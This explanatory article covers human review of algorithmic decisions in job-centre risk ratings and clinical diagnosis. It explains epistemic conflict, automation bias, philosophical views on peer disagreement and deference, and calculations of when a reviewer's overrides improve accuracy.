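# Human oversight of automated decisions when the reviewer and the algorithm disagree

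## What a human reviewer of automated decisions is asked to do

Human oversight of automated decisions means giving a person the power to check and change an algorithm's output. Hospitals, lenders, courts and public agencies use algorithms to score people and sort cases, and lawmakers often want a person to check the score before it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A reviewer is anyone who can accept, change or reject an algorithm's output in a particular case. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the algorithm's output.

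The reviewer at one European public employment service is a counsellor. People who lose their jobs must register with the service to receive benefits, and the counsellor must rate each person's risk of long-term unemployment (twelve months or more out of work, involuntarily) as low, medium or high. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) describe this process after they added a predictive model in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*. The counsellor ran the model, looked at its rating, and either kept it or replaced it with her own. She then stated her confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5. In some job centres she also saw a SHAP explanation, which listed six input features that had pushed the model's prediction up or down.

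Suppose the jobseeker has a college degree and the model rates him as high-risk. The counsellor believes that graduates find work more easily, so the rating looks wrong to her. Her job is to keep the rating if it is right and change it if it is wrong. To do that, she has to tell an error from a correct prediction that surprises her. Apart from the model, she has only the file, the conversation and her own beliefs about graduates to go on.

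### In the loop and on the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that people use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely, both for an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting such roles by what happens when the person does nothing. A person in the loop has a constitutive role, which they compare to a gate, because the process yields no decision without her contribution. A person on the loop has a corrective role, which they compare to a switch, because the process reaches a decision by itself and she can prevent or change it.

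The counsellor is a gate, because no final rating exists until she enters one. A small change would make her a switch, if the model's rating went into the file at the end of each day unless she objected. She would be judging the same question about the same graduate, but if she did nothing, the graduate would get the model's rating instead of none. A well-known engineering scale of automation puts these two arrangements on adjacent levels, with the computer acting if the human approves at level 5 and the human getting a limited time to veto at level 6. Baum and Laux think the scale hides a difference in kind, and that seems right for questions of responsibility.

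Neither position guarantees that the person in it checks the decisions. A counsellor who clicks "approve" on every rating oversees nothing, even though every rating must pass through her. A monitor who watches carefully and never steps in does not change the outputs she lets pass, but she may be doing the job well, because she would have stopped a bad one. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human oversight" for a corrective role whose holder is prepared and actually able to intervene. Timing also limits that ability. An auditor who reads last week's ratings can have the model retrained, but she cannot change last week's decisions before they take effect.

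In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the people who do a task with an AI system from the people who oversee that work. In their hospital example, a radiologist reads brain scans with the help of automated flags, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The counsellor does some of both, because she produces the rating and is also the only check on the model for this jobseeker. Baum and Laux see a drawback in combining the roles, since running a process makes a person familiar with it but may take away the distance that checking requires.

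How hard the reviewer's job is depends on what the organisation wants from it. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and describe three increasingly demanding forms. Handover means taking control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Error detection means spotting a bad output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means doing this while also leaving good outputs alone. At its highest level, called complementarity, the person and the system together decide better than either does alone. The graduate's case calls for synergy because the system hasn't crashed or given a warning, and the counsellor can do harm by intervening.

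### When the reviewer and the algorithm differ

The rating is easier to analyse as a yes-or-no prediction of whether the graduate will still be out of work in a year. The counsellor's own judgement and the model's output can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| Counsellor's judgement | Algorithm's output | Do they differ? | If she keeps her judgement | If she adopts the output |
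|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | Correct decision | Correct decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | Shared error stands | Shared error stands |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | She corrects the algorithm's error | She lets the error through |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | She introduces an error | The algorithm corrects her |

A reviewer can change the outcome of a single case only when she disagrees with the algorithm, and the change can make the decision better or worse. When they agree, the decision stands whether it is right or wrong. If both have made the same mistake, she has no reason to look for it.

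*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues to classify what people do when their first judgement differs from the AI's advice. A person who was right and rejects wrong advice shows correct self-reliance, while one who accepts it shows over-reliance. A person who was wrong and switches to correct advice shows correct AI reliance, while one who refuses to switch shows incorrect self-reliance. Von Felten and colleagues add that nobody can infer reliance when the first judgement and the advice coincide, because following the advice and agreeing with it look identical. Their participants therefore gave an estimate before they saw any advice. A file that holds only the final rating lacks that baseline, so a reader can't tell whether a counsellor who left a "high" rating in place agreed with it, gave in, or never really looked.

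The yes-or-no version leaves out cases where the person and the tool disagree and both are wrong. Those participants had to choose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever, so a participant could diagnose a cold and the tool could output dengue when the patient had influenza. The participant would then be wrong whether they kept their own answer or switched to the tool's.

Ideally, the counsellor would show appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a two-part definition, in which a person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and must then act on the difference. Acting on it is mostly a matter of authority and nerve. Telling correct advice from incorrect is difficult in the graduate's case because the last two rows of the table look the same to the counsellor. In both, she expects the graduate to find work and the screen shows a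 high risk. If she knew which row she was in, she would already know how the year would turn out and would not need the model. Experience does not help her much either. The outcome takes a year to arrive, and the counsellors at this service got no feedback on the accuracy of their judgements, according to Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, a later paper on the same experiment.

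More detail on the screen does not necessarily help people sort these cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 online participants judged used-car prices with AI advice that combined two assessments, one based on photos and one on specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The advice was correct 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement did not make it more likely to be right. Participants who could see the assessments agree still followed the advice more often, while seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. The extra detail did not make participants better at telling accurate advice from flawed advice. However, a counsellor may know her jobseekers better than these participants knew the cars.

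### Epistemic conflict

The counsellor and the algorithm disagree about this graduate because of what Wan and colleagues call epistemic conflict, a clash between the reviewer's prior belief and her understanding of how the algorithm works. On their account, people predict outcomes with simple causal models, in which a few features each push the result in one direction. In the counsellor's causal model, a degree lowers the risk of long-term unemployment, and she believes this before she sees any output. From the ratings on her screen, and from the explanation if she gets one, she infers that the algorithm treats a degree as raising the risk.

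The notation is short. Write R_h for the human's model and R_a for the model that she attributes to the algorithm. For the graduate:

- R_h: {education = college} ↦ not long-term unemployed
- R_a: {education = college} ↦ long-term unemployed

What the reviewer does is then a function of three things, the case and the two models:

I × R × R → A

Here, I is the set of possible cases, R is the set of models simple enough for a person to hold in mind, and A is the set of available actions. The counsellor can keep the rating, raise it or lower it. When R_h and R_a point in opposite directions on a case, she has a motive to reject or revise the output, but the formula does not specify whether she will. Wan and colleagues say that how a person picks an action varies with the task.

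The model used ninety-five features and interactions between them, but the counsellor's picture of it has only a handful of attributes, so she may be disagreeing with a simplified version of it. She may also mistake the explanation for a claim about causes. In their 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues give the example of an explanation that lists "aged 56 or over" as a reason for a high rating. The age group raised the algorithm's score, but a reader will easily conclude that being 56 or older causes long-term unemployment, which may be false.

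The same goes for the degree. Graduates in general may find work quickly, while graduates who share the rest of this man's record may not. In that case the counsellor's belief is true, but it is not a good reason to change the model's rating, which is also correct, and nothing on the screen would show her this.

The researchers inferred the counsellors' belief from how the group adjusted ratings, so an individual counsellor may not hold it.

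Two other kinds of disagreement look similar. The first is about values. The counsellor might accept that the graduate's risk is high but still think that scarce training places should go to people without qualifications. She would then be objecting to how the rating is used, and nothing about his later employment could settle the disagreement.

The counsellor and the model can also disagree because they have different information. If the graduate mentions that he signed an employment contract this morning, the counsellor has good grounds to lower the rating, whatever she believes about degrees. A sensible model given that fact would presumably lower it too. This differs from an epistemic conflict, which remains even when both have the same information.

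In practice, prior beliefs are hard to separate from information, since a counsellor's belief about graduates may summarise what they learned from the many graduates they have met. Wan and colleagues write that human prior beliefs can contain useful knowledge that the algorithm lacks, and that conflict can then improve decisions. They also hold that an organisation cannot determine in advance whether conflict will help or harm. That may be too strong for an agency with good records of past overrides and their outcomes, but it is roughly true for an individual counsellor.

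### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Older research describes the ways in which people misuse algorithmic advice, and three of its terms come up constantly in debates on oversight.

Automation bias means following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The term comes from aviation, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied it to the errors of pilots who relied on automated cues instead of vigilantly seeking information. Some pilots acted on a false cue, and others failed to act because no cue came. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) instead distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about it and follow the machine anyway. Both forms require contrary evidence to be available. A counsellor who keeps the high rating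 despite the signed contract on her desk shows automation bias, but not necessarily one who keeps it despite a hunch about graduates, because the hunch may be worth nothing.

Algorithm aversion means discounting an algorithm's output, typically after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) to explain why people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to stake their bonus on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats this tendency to comply too little as the opposite of complying too much, and identifies the type of task and the level of automation as signs of which is likely to dominate.

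Selective adherence means following an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. The idea comes from research on public-sector decisions, in which experimenters varied the ethnic background of a teacher whose performance was being predicted.

Wan and colleagues argue that a person's general trust in algorithms, the usual explanation for automation bias and algorithm aversion, cannot explain single decisions. Once formed, this trust stays fairly constant while the person works with a system. They compare it to trust in a friend, whose suggestions one may be inclined to take while still turning some down. Suppose a counsellor who distrusts the model overrides its rating of a graduate but keeps its rating of a school-leaver. Her general distrust cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases. The graduate's degree can explain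 it, because only the graduate's rating contradicted something she believed.

Participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues lost confidence in a model after watching it work, and Jovchevski and colleagues list workload, time pressure and accountability among the things that make automation bias more or less likely. These attitudes and conditions mostly affect how often a reviewer overrides the algorithm, while epistemic conflict affects which outputs she overrides. If she keeps settling such conflicts in favour of what she already believed, the result is selective adherence. Whether this does harm depends on whether the belief was true.

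## Philosophical arguments on whom to believe when reviewer and algorithm disagree

Psychologists can find out which outputs a reviewer overrides, but which ones she should override is partly a philosophical question. Philosophers were debating a version of it about people before anyone applied it to algorithms. They ask what a person should believe when someone with the same evidence and about the same ability reaches a different conclusion.

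In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old patient whose symptoms could mean a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach or bowel problem. The physician suspects the less urgent problem and wants to send the patient home with an outpatient appointment. The hospital's diagnostic system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission and heart tests.

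Made-up numbers help show how far apart the positions are. Suppose the physician puts the chance of a cardiac event at 5% and the system at 60%, and that she would admit anyone whose chance is above 10%, because a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.

### Disagreement between peers

David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill equally, each working out the shares in her head. They have done this often and have been right equally often, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the other's figure as in her own, even if one of them calculated correctly.

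Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) is the best-known statement of the equal weight view. On this view, when a person learns that an adviser disagrees with her, she should assign the same probability to being right as she would have assigned, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. She should not count the disputed reasoning as evidence that she is the better reasoner. If she could, she could conclude that she was more reliable than a peer just by disagreeing with him often enough, without ever checking an answer.

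Elga's view gives the two opinions equal weight only when the reviewer and the system are equally likely to be right when they disagree. A physician who expected the system to be right in two out of three such disagreements should end up one-third confident in her own diagnosis. Elga's advice to a reviewer is therefore to judge how the system's record compares with her own and to keep to that judgment when an output looks wrong. The comparison depends on both error rates and on how the errors overlap.

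Elga and Christensen both allow an exception for absurd answers. If one friend announces a share larger than the whole bill, the other can safely assume a slip. The exception is risky for reviewers because a surprising output can easily feel absurd. A fair test is whether the reviewer would have agreed in advance that this sort of output means something has gone wrong. A jobseeker's recorded age of 210 would pass this test, but a graduate's high risk of long-term unemployment would not.

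Thomas Kelly rejects equal weight in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). On his total evidence view, what a person may reasonably believe depends on both the original evidence and what her peers think of it. If she read the evidence correctly and her peer misread it, she can stay closer to her own opinion than he can to his. Kelly objects that equal weight would let two people who have both misread the evidence become reasonable just by averaging their opinions. That objection seems fair, but his own view is harder to use because a reviewer who has misread a file usually feels the same as one who has read it well.

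In the cardiac case, the equal weight view requires a physician who regards the system as her peer to change her estimate substantially. Simple averaging, one way to apply this view, raises her estimate from 5% to 32.5%, and she admits the patient. Kelly would have her re-examine the heart tracing and the history. If these do favour a gut problem, she may stay near 5%. But she must still give the system's output some weight, and that weight must be less than one-eleventh for her estimate to stay below her 10% threshold.

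### Authority and pre-emption

If the system is clearly better than the physician, she might do best to stop weighing her own evidence at all. Joseph Raz developed this idea for law and government in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He holds that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than just adding to them. The authority is legitimate if the person follows the reasons that already apply to her better by obeying it than by deciding for herself. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her account, the fact that an authority believes something gives a person a reason to believe it, and that reason replaces her other reasons.

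Raz's argument is about error rates. Suppose the system makes fewer mistakes than the physician over some range of cases, and she gives its output extra weight but follows her own judgment whenever her reasons seem strong enough. She will probably do better than she did alone. She will still do worse than if she had always followed the system, unless she is right more often than it is in the cases where she feels sure. Whether she is right more often in those cases is an empirical question, and much of the case for human oversight depends on the answer.

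Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal part, and gets a whole number, the mistake may be small but anyone can see it. A total that is off by several thousand may look normal until someone adds the numbers again. A reviewer can therefore catch some errors without redoing the algorithm's work, but those errors may not be the most harmful ones.

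Jennifer Lackey, a critic of pre-emption, argues in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that a person who has set aside her own evidence has no way to notice an expert's outrageous error. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose word a person weighs along with all the other evidence.

The cardiac case as told does not distinguish these views very well, since caution and the system's output favor the same decision. Swapping the numbers helps, so that the physician fears a heart attack but the system rates the risk as low.

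| What the physician does with the output | She estimates 5%, the system 60% | She estimates 60%, the system 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 5%: sends the patient home | 60%: admits the patient |
| Averages it with her own estimate | 32.5%: admits the patient | 32.5%: admits the patient |
| Lets it replace her own estimate | 60%: admits the patient | 5%: sends the patient home |

Because sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is much worse than admitting one who isn't, averaging the two opinions leads to admission whether it is the physician or the algorithm that predicts a heart attack. Under pre-emption, the patient goes home even when an experienced physician thinks a heart attack is probably under way. Most people would want overwhelming evidence that the algorithm is better than the physician before accepting that. High average accuracy would not be enough, because the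 algorithm may still be less accurate for patients like this one.

### Whether an algorithm can be a peer or an authority

Elga counts two people as peers if they are equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree. A system with a good enough record could meet that definition without giving reasons. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) note in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that other philosophers usually require more, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, which are hard to apply to software.

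*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) gives the most weight to reasons. Two physicians who disagree can each explain how they weighed the evidence, and one may persuade the other or both may decide they need another test. A diagnostic system can't respond to a physician's arguments. She could adjust its settings until the output looked sensible, but it would then no longer be a check on her own judgement. Kempt and Nagel say that if she simply picks a side, she has decided the disagreement without resolving it.

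They doubt that explanation tools fix this. Methods such as LIME, like SHAP, estimate how much each input feature mattered, and the physician interprets those estimates using her own medical assumptions. A colleague would have told her how he weighed the evidence, but with these tools she has to work that out herself.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, are more hopeful about transparency, because practitioners who understand how a model reaches its recommendations can engage with them critically. The premise that a machine cannot answer questions is also dated. Kempt and Nagel had pattern-recognising diagnostic systems in mind, whereas a current language model can generate reasons for a diagnosis and replies to objections. However, those reasons may have nothing to do with how the model reached the diagnosis.

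It is not obvious that an algorithm must give reasons to be believed. The philosopher Alex London points out that physicians prescribed aspirin for a long time with little idea of how it worked, and still know little about how lithium works. They relied on trials. Discussing this argument in *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) accepts that accuracy is often sufficient, but argues that it is not sufficient for most decisions a physician makes with a patient. On his account, expertise enables a physician to give advice, but the advice is legitimate because the patient can question her reasoning. If she can only report that the system's output was "cardiac", the patient has nobody to question about it. She also has to interpret how statistics about the average case apply to the particular patient.

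Funer's argument about what a physician owes her patient is compatible with London's argument about what she may believe. An algorithm's good track record can justify some confidence in an output that nobody can explain, while still leaving the physician with little to tell her patient.

### What opacity does to a clinician's justification

Pozzi and colleagues place a 2020 article by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens under deference, the position that clinicians should follow the algorithm when they disagree with it, but Grote and Berens are less decided. They imagine a clinician who is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease while an algorithm reports a different one with similar confidence. They ask whether she should wake her superior for another opinion, or whether the superior could fairly complain that the algorithm had already given a clear answer.

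Grote and Berens think a clinician who disagrees with an algorithm has very little basis for deciding which of them is right. Some algorithms are opaque because companies keep them secret, and others because clinicians lack the technical training to understand them. Regulation and education can help with both problems. But a deep neural network is also opaque because of its mathematical form, which disclosure cannot make intelligible. The clinician also cannot simply compare her confidence with the network's, because such networks tend to be overconfident and a person's 80% may mean something quite different from a network's. If both figures were well calibrated, there would be a best way to combine them. Since they are not, Grote and Berens say, she can basically either keep her diagnosis or switch to the algorithm's.

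Grote and Berens write that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice, especially for a novice", because the algorithm has probably learned from the judgements of a number of experts. Later authors quote this sentence, but Pozzi and colleagues leave out "especially for a novice" and the argument that follows. In that argument, Grote and Berens apply a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. A person may take a speaker's word if the speaker is well placed to know and better placed than she is, and if she recognises this and has no evidence to the contrary. A clinician cannot tell how well placed an opaque, overconfident algorithm is, so in their view deferring lacks proper support, although clinicians will still feel drawn to it.

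Deferring to the algorithm is attractive partly because it protects the clinician. If things go wrong, a clinician who followed the algorithm can point to its accuracy, while one who overruled it looks as if she ignored evidence. Grote and Berens expect this to encourage defensive medicine, and they worry that clinicians will start to interpret patients' symptoms to fit the output. In the cardiac case this does little harm, because the defensive choice is to admit the patient. If the numbers were swapped, the output would give the clinician an excuse to discharge someone she was worried about.

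Their account of the clinician's bind is persuasive, but they conclude too quickly that the equal weight view favours deferring. Giving both opinions equal weight would leave her undecided between the two diagnoses. An undecided clinician has a good reason to order another test or wake her superior, so she has more than two options.

Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues also discuss, defend deference more plainly. They think a practitioner who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. They regret this result because it conflicts with patient-centred medicine. A practitioner's know-how may sometimes excuse her for departing from the output, but she must then justify doing so. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of superhuman accuracy are often inflated, and that treatment decisions depend on more than accuracy.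 The strength of the first reply varies by system and will diminish as systems improve, but the second would hold even for a system that never made a wrong diagnosis.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel want hospitals to use accurate systems without leaving a physician alone with an output she can neither question nor ignore. Their rule of disagreement works as follows:

1. The physician in charge examines the evidence and makes her own diagnosis.
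2. The system produces a diagnosis from the evidence without her help.
3. If the system confirms her diagnosis with sufficiently high confidence, the matter is settled and nobody needs to do anything more.
4. If the system contradicts her, she must get a second opinion from another physician, and the two exchange reasons.
5. She settles on the final diagnosis and remains responsible for it.

Kempt and Nagel defend the fourth step with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He disagrees with her but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. They say that she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, since he can no longer take responsibility for it. They think an AI system is in the same position from the start.

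The analogy works for responsibility but less well for belief. The dead colleague's note is still evidence, and a physician who knew how good he was would be foolish to ignore it. The rule partly reflects this, since it has her consult someone else when the system contradicts her.

A second reviewer helps with epistemic conflict only to the extent that she does not share the prior belief that caused it. In the cardiac case, the physician has to call a colleague before she discharges the patient. If the colleague also suspects a gut problem, the rule lets them send the patient home, although neither has found out why the system gave a high probability. If the two physicians trained in similar hospitals and hold the same beliefs about which symptoms point to the heart, the second opinion may only repeat the first. The same would happen in the job centre if the counsellor asked a colleague who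 also believed that graduates find work easily.

The order of the steps matters too. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short summary of the proposal, Kempt and Nagel (2021) acknowledge that a physician might let the system go first and then work backwards to a diagnosis that fits its output. They suggest building the system to respond only to a diagnosis she has already entered, and appealing to professional ethics. The technical fix sounds more dependable, and it would also record what she thought before she saw the output.

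Kempt and Nagel accept that the rule saves a hospital no time on the first diagnosis and that a clinic without physicians cannot apply it. They say that where no doctor is available, the need for care outweighs their concerns about responsibility, provided that developers have built tools laypeople can use.

### Whether agreement settles anything

The third step drew the sharpest criticism. *Agree to disagree* (Jongsma and Sand, 2022) argues that a physician must still justify her diagnosis when an algorithm agrees with it. Two people can reach the same conclusion by different rules of thumb, for incompatible reasons, or by luck. Human colleagues can find this out by talking to each other. A physician cannot find out why an opaque system agreed or disagreed with her, so she has no better grounds for relying on its output when it agrees than when it disagrees.

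If they are right, the rule serves no purpose, because every case would require a second physician whether or not the system agreed, and diagnosis with AI would take longer than diagnosis without it. Jongsma and Sand give this as a reason to reject the rule. They prefer to make systems easier to interpret and to train physicians to watch for falling accuracy and poor input data.

Some arithmetic supports Kempt and Nagel up to a point. If a physician and a system each get a yes-or-no diagnosis right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right about 94% of the time, and the physician can benefit from this without knowing the system's reasons. But if they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree. The argument from Grote and Berens for trusting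 the algorithm, that it learned from expert clinicians, is also a reason to expect shared mistakes.

Agreement therefore has some value, but how much depends on how the reviewer's errors relate to the algorithm's, which can't be determined from a single case. A hospital could estimate this value by sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second physician. That would cost far less than reviewing every case, and it would catch some of what Pozzi and colleagues, following Rosenbacke and colleagues, call false confirmation, in which the clinician and the system agree on a wrong answer and the clinician becomes more certain of it.

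Luxton (2022), in *AI decision-support*, is friendlier to the proposal. He describes it as consistent with keeping a physician in the loop, since a person makes the final decision and physicians still check what increasingly autonomous systems do. The title of another commentary in the same journal raises the question of whether physicians who request a second opinion are "really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic". The question is a good one because Kempt and Nagel themselves describe many second opinions as informal, and a busy physician may accept a trusted colleague's view without hearing the reasons. If hospitals tolerate that between people, opacity alone cannot rule out using a machine for second opinions.

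Pozzi and colleagues add two practical objections. Some treatments cannot wait for another physician, and the second physician may propose a third course of action, leaving three opinions to reconcile.

### Defeaters

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, would give the reviewer more information to work with, whereas everyone discussed so far takes the output as given and asks how much it should count. They argue that users often have no independent way to check an output, so they make bad decisions when the system is wrong. Such users also break what philosophers call the norm of practical reasoning, commonly stated as the rule that people should act only on what they know. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that designers supply defeaters, meaning information that an output is wrong or that the system is unreliable in the particular case.

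The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, usually illustrated with a wall that looks red. If someone looking at the wall learns that a red lamp is shining on it, she has an undercutting defeater, which takes away her reason for thinking the wall is red without showing that it is another colour. If the painter tells her that he painted the wall white, she has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think her belief is false.

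For the cardiac patient, an undercutting defeater might be a warning that a sensor had come loose during the heart tracing, or that the system performs poorly on people with this patient's medical history. Either warning would entitle the physician to discount the system's 60% estimate, but it would not show that the heart was healthy, and she would still have to decide whether her own 5% estimate was good enough. A rebutting defeater might be a separate, reliable heart test that found nothing wrong. She could then reasonably send the patient home.

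Buijsman and Veluwenkamp want designers to identify the ways a system can go wrong and build defeaters for each. Their case study is the risk classification algorithm of the Dutch tax agency, the agency at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal. An official who sees only that a claim is high-risk cannot tell whether it is improper. An undercutting defeater could be a notice that the family's income data are out of date, or that the training data included few similar families. A rebutting defeater could be the family's invoices, if they prove that the claim was correct.

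The distinction also helps with epistemic conflict. The counsellor's belief that graduates find work easily is independent information about this jobseeker only if it rests on something the data did not capture. Otherwise it is not a rebutting defeater like the signed employment contract, even though it feels like one to her. A reviewer who wants to override the algorithm can ask whether her reason would still count if the algorithm had already taken it into account.

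Defeaters have limits. Designers can only warn about failures they have thought of, so a screen without warnings does not prove that an output is sound. If too many warnings were false, reviewers would learn to ignore them. Good rebutting evidence can also be expensive: a hospital that could cheaply run a decisive heart test on everyone would have little need for the system's prediction. Still, a defeater gives the reviewer information specific to the patient, which a track record or a theory of authority cannot provide.

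### Different kinds of disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues think participants in the debate have been too eager to end disagreements. They criticise three approaches: deferring, seeking a second opinion, and a general policy of letting clinicians overrule the system. They note that ethical guidelines and laws often require that a person be able to overrule an AI system, but don't specify when the person should do so. In their view, all three approaches assume that someone has to be the authority and that the clinician and the system are opponents.

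In their own hypothetical example, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr. Parker would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The evidence on small clots is mixed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

Pozzi and colleagues describe several reasons Dr. Parker and the system might disagree. They might have different evidence, since Dr. Parker can see how the patient looks and hear that the patient fears bleeding again, while the system may have little more than the scan. They might weigh the same evidence differently, for instance if both take the earlier bleeding into account but set different baselines for acceptable risk. The disagreement might also be about values, since both recommendations are cautious but one guards against another clot and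 the other against a haemorrhage.

Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. When the two sides have different evidence, Dr. Parker can combine it. Pozzi and colleagues imagine her choosing a short course of blood thinners, which neither side had proposed. She might also repeat a test, adjust a dose or refer the patient to a specialist. They argue that disagreement can be valuable because it reveals uncertainty that would otherwise go unnoticed, and they reject any standard protocol for all cases.

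Their classification is useful because it explains why a theory built on restaurant bills fits medicine badly. A bill has one correct total, but the right treatment can differ between two patients with the same scan because they care about different things. The argument is weaker for predictions. The cardiac patient either will or will not have an event, and a compromise between the two estimates is only as good as the reasons for it. Dr. Parker's short course might also be worse than either original plan if it brings some risk of bleeding without preventing the next clot.

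A more serious difficulty is that the clinician has to know what kind of disagreement she is in. Pozzi and colleagues concede that the more types of evidence a system can process, the harder it is for Dr. Parker to see how much weight each factor received. She may think the system lacked information that it actually had but gave little weight. Pozzi and colleagues also claim that disagreement makes clinicians more careful, but they support this claim about behaviour by analogy with science and democratic politics and do not test it on clinicians.

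For the 68-year-old, their approach starts with what the physician knows that the system may not. If the patient mentioned that the pain comes only after meals, and nobody entered that in the record, the physician has a reason to doubt the output. If the system had the same history and test results as the physician, she has much less reason to doubt it, and it would be sensible to observe the patient for a few hours and repeat the test. Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether physicians should tell patients about such disagreements, but a patient deciding whether to go home with a possible heart attack would presumably want to know.

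## When an override improves on the algorithm

How often an override is right depends on how accurate the reviewer and the algorithm are and on how far their mistakes overlap. A reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm tends to be wrong more often than right when the two disagree. Suppose the employment service's algorithm correctly predicts whether a jobseeker will still be out of work in a year in 85% of cases, and the counsellor, working alone, is right in 75%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is equally likely to be wrong about a jobseeker whether or not the algorithm is.

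### Counting the disagreements

Multiplying the accuracies gives the share of cases of each kind.

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor right | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Counsellor wrong | 21.25% | 3.75% |

They disagree in 32.5% of cases, and the algorithm is right in about 65% of those. Call a disagreement justified if the counsellor is right and unjustified if the algorithm is. Let s be the share of justified disagreements that end in an override, and f the share of unjustified disagreements that do. If she never rejects an output she agrees with, then

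joint accuracy = 0.85 + 0.1125s − 0.2125f

The algorithm achieves 0.85 with nobody checking it. Overriding improves on this only if 0.1125s is larger than 0.2125f, so s has to be more than about 1.9 times f.

A counsellor who overrides in 60% of the justified disagreements and 20% of the unjustified ones raises accuracy to 87.5%. If she instead overrides in 40% of the unjustified ones, accuracy falls to 83.25%. She is still better than chance at choosing which outputs to reject, but the service would be more accurate without her overrides. If she can't tell a wrong output from a surprising correct one, she overrides in justified and unjustified disagreements at the same rate (s = f), and each override lowers accuracy on average. Overriding in half of all disagreements gives 80%, and overriding in all of them gives 75%, which is her own accuracy.

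Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of this condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the algorithm is more accurate than the reviewer, and the reviewer doesn't change outputs they agree on, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if justified overrides outnumber unjustified ones. They also collected counts from seven clinical studies in which physicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's diagnosis and then made a final decision. Both s and f can be calculated from these counts.

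| Study | Physicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | s | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |
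| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |

In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the physicians, the final decisions were worse than the AI's. In the three where the physicians and AI did best together, the physicians were already slightly better than the AI. So none of the seven studies shows less accurate physicians improving on a more accurate AI. However, five of them used a simulated AI, and real systems may make errors that are easier to spot.

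Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. I would expect a low s if that were the explanation, but s is high.

The physicians in those studies kept roughly 85% or more of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted. They lost accuracy because they also kept most of their wrong diagnoses, so they overrode the AI too often.

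### Shared blind spots

Independent errors are a generous assumption. Keep both accuracies the same, but suppose that the counsellor and the algorithm are both wrong in 10% of cases instead of 3.75%. The algorithm is wrong in 15% of cases, so only 5% are left in which she is right and it is wrong. She is wrong in 25%, so in 15% it is right and she is wrong. The formula becomes

joint accuracy = 0.85 + 0.05s − 0.15f

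and s now has to be more than 3 times f. Even a counsellor who always knew when to override would reach only 90%, compared with 96.25% when the errors were independent.

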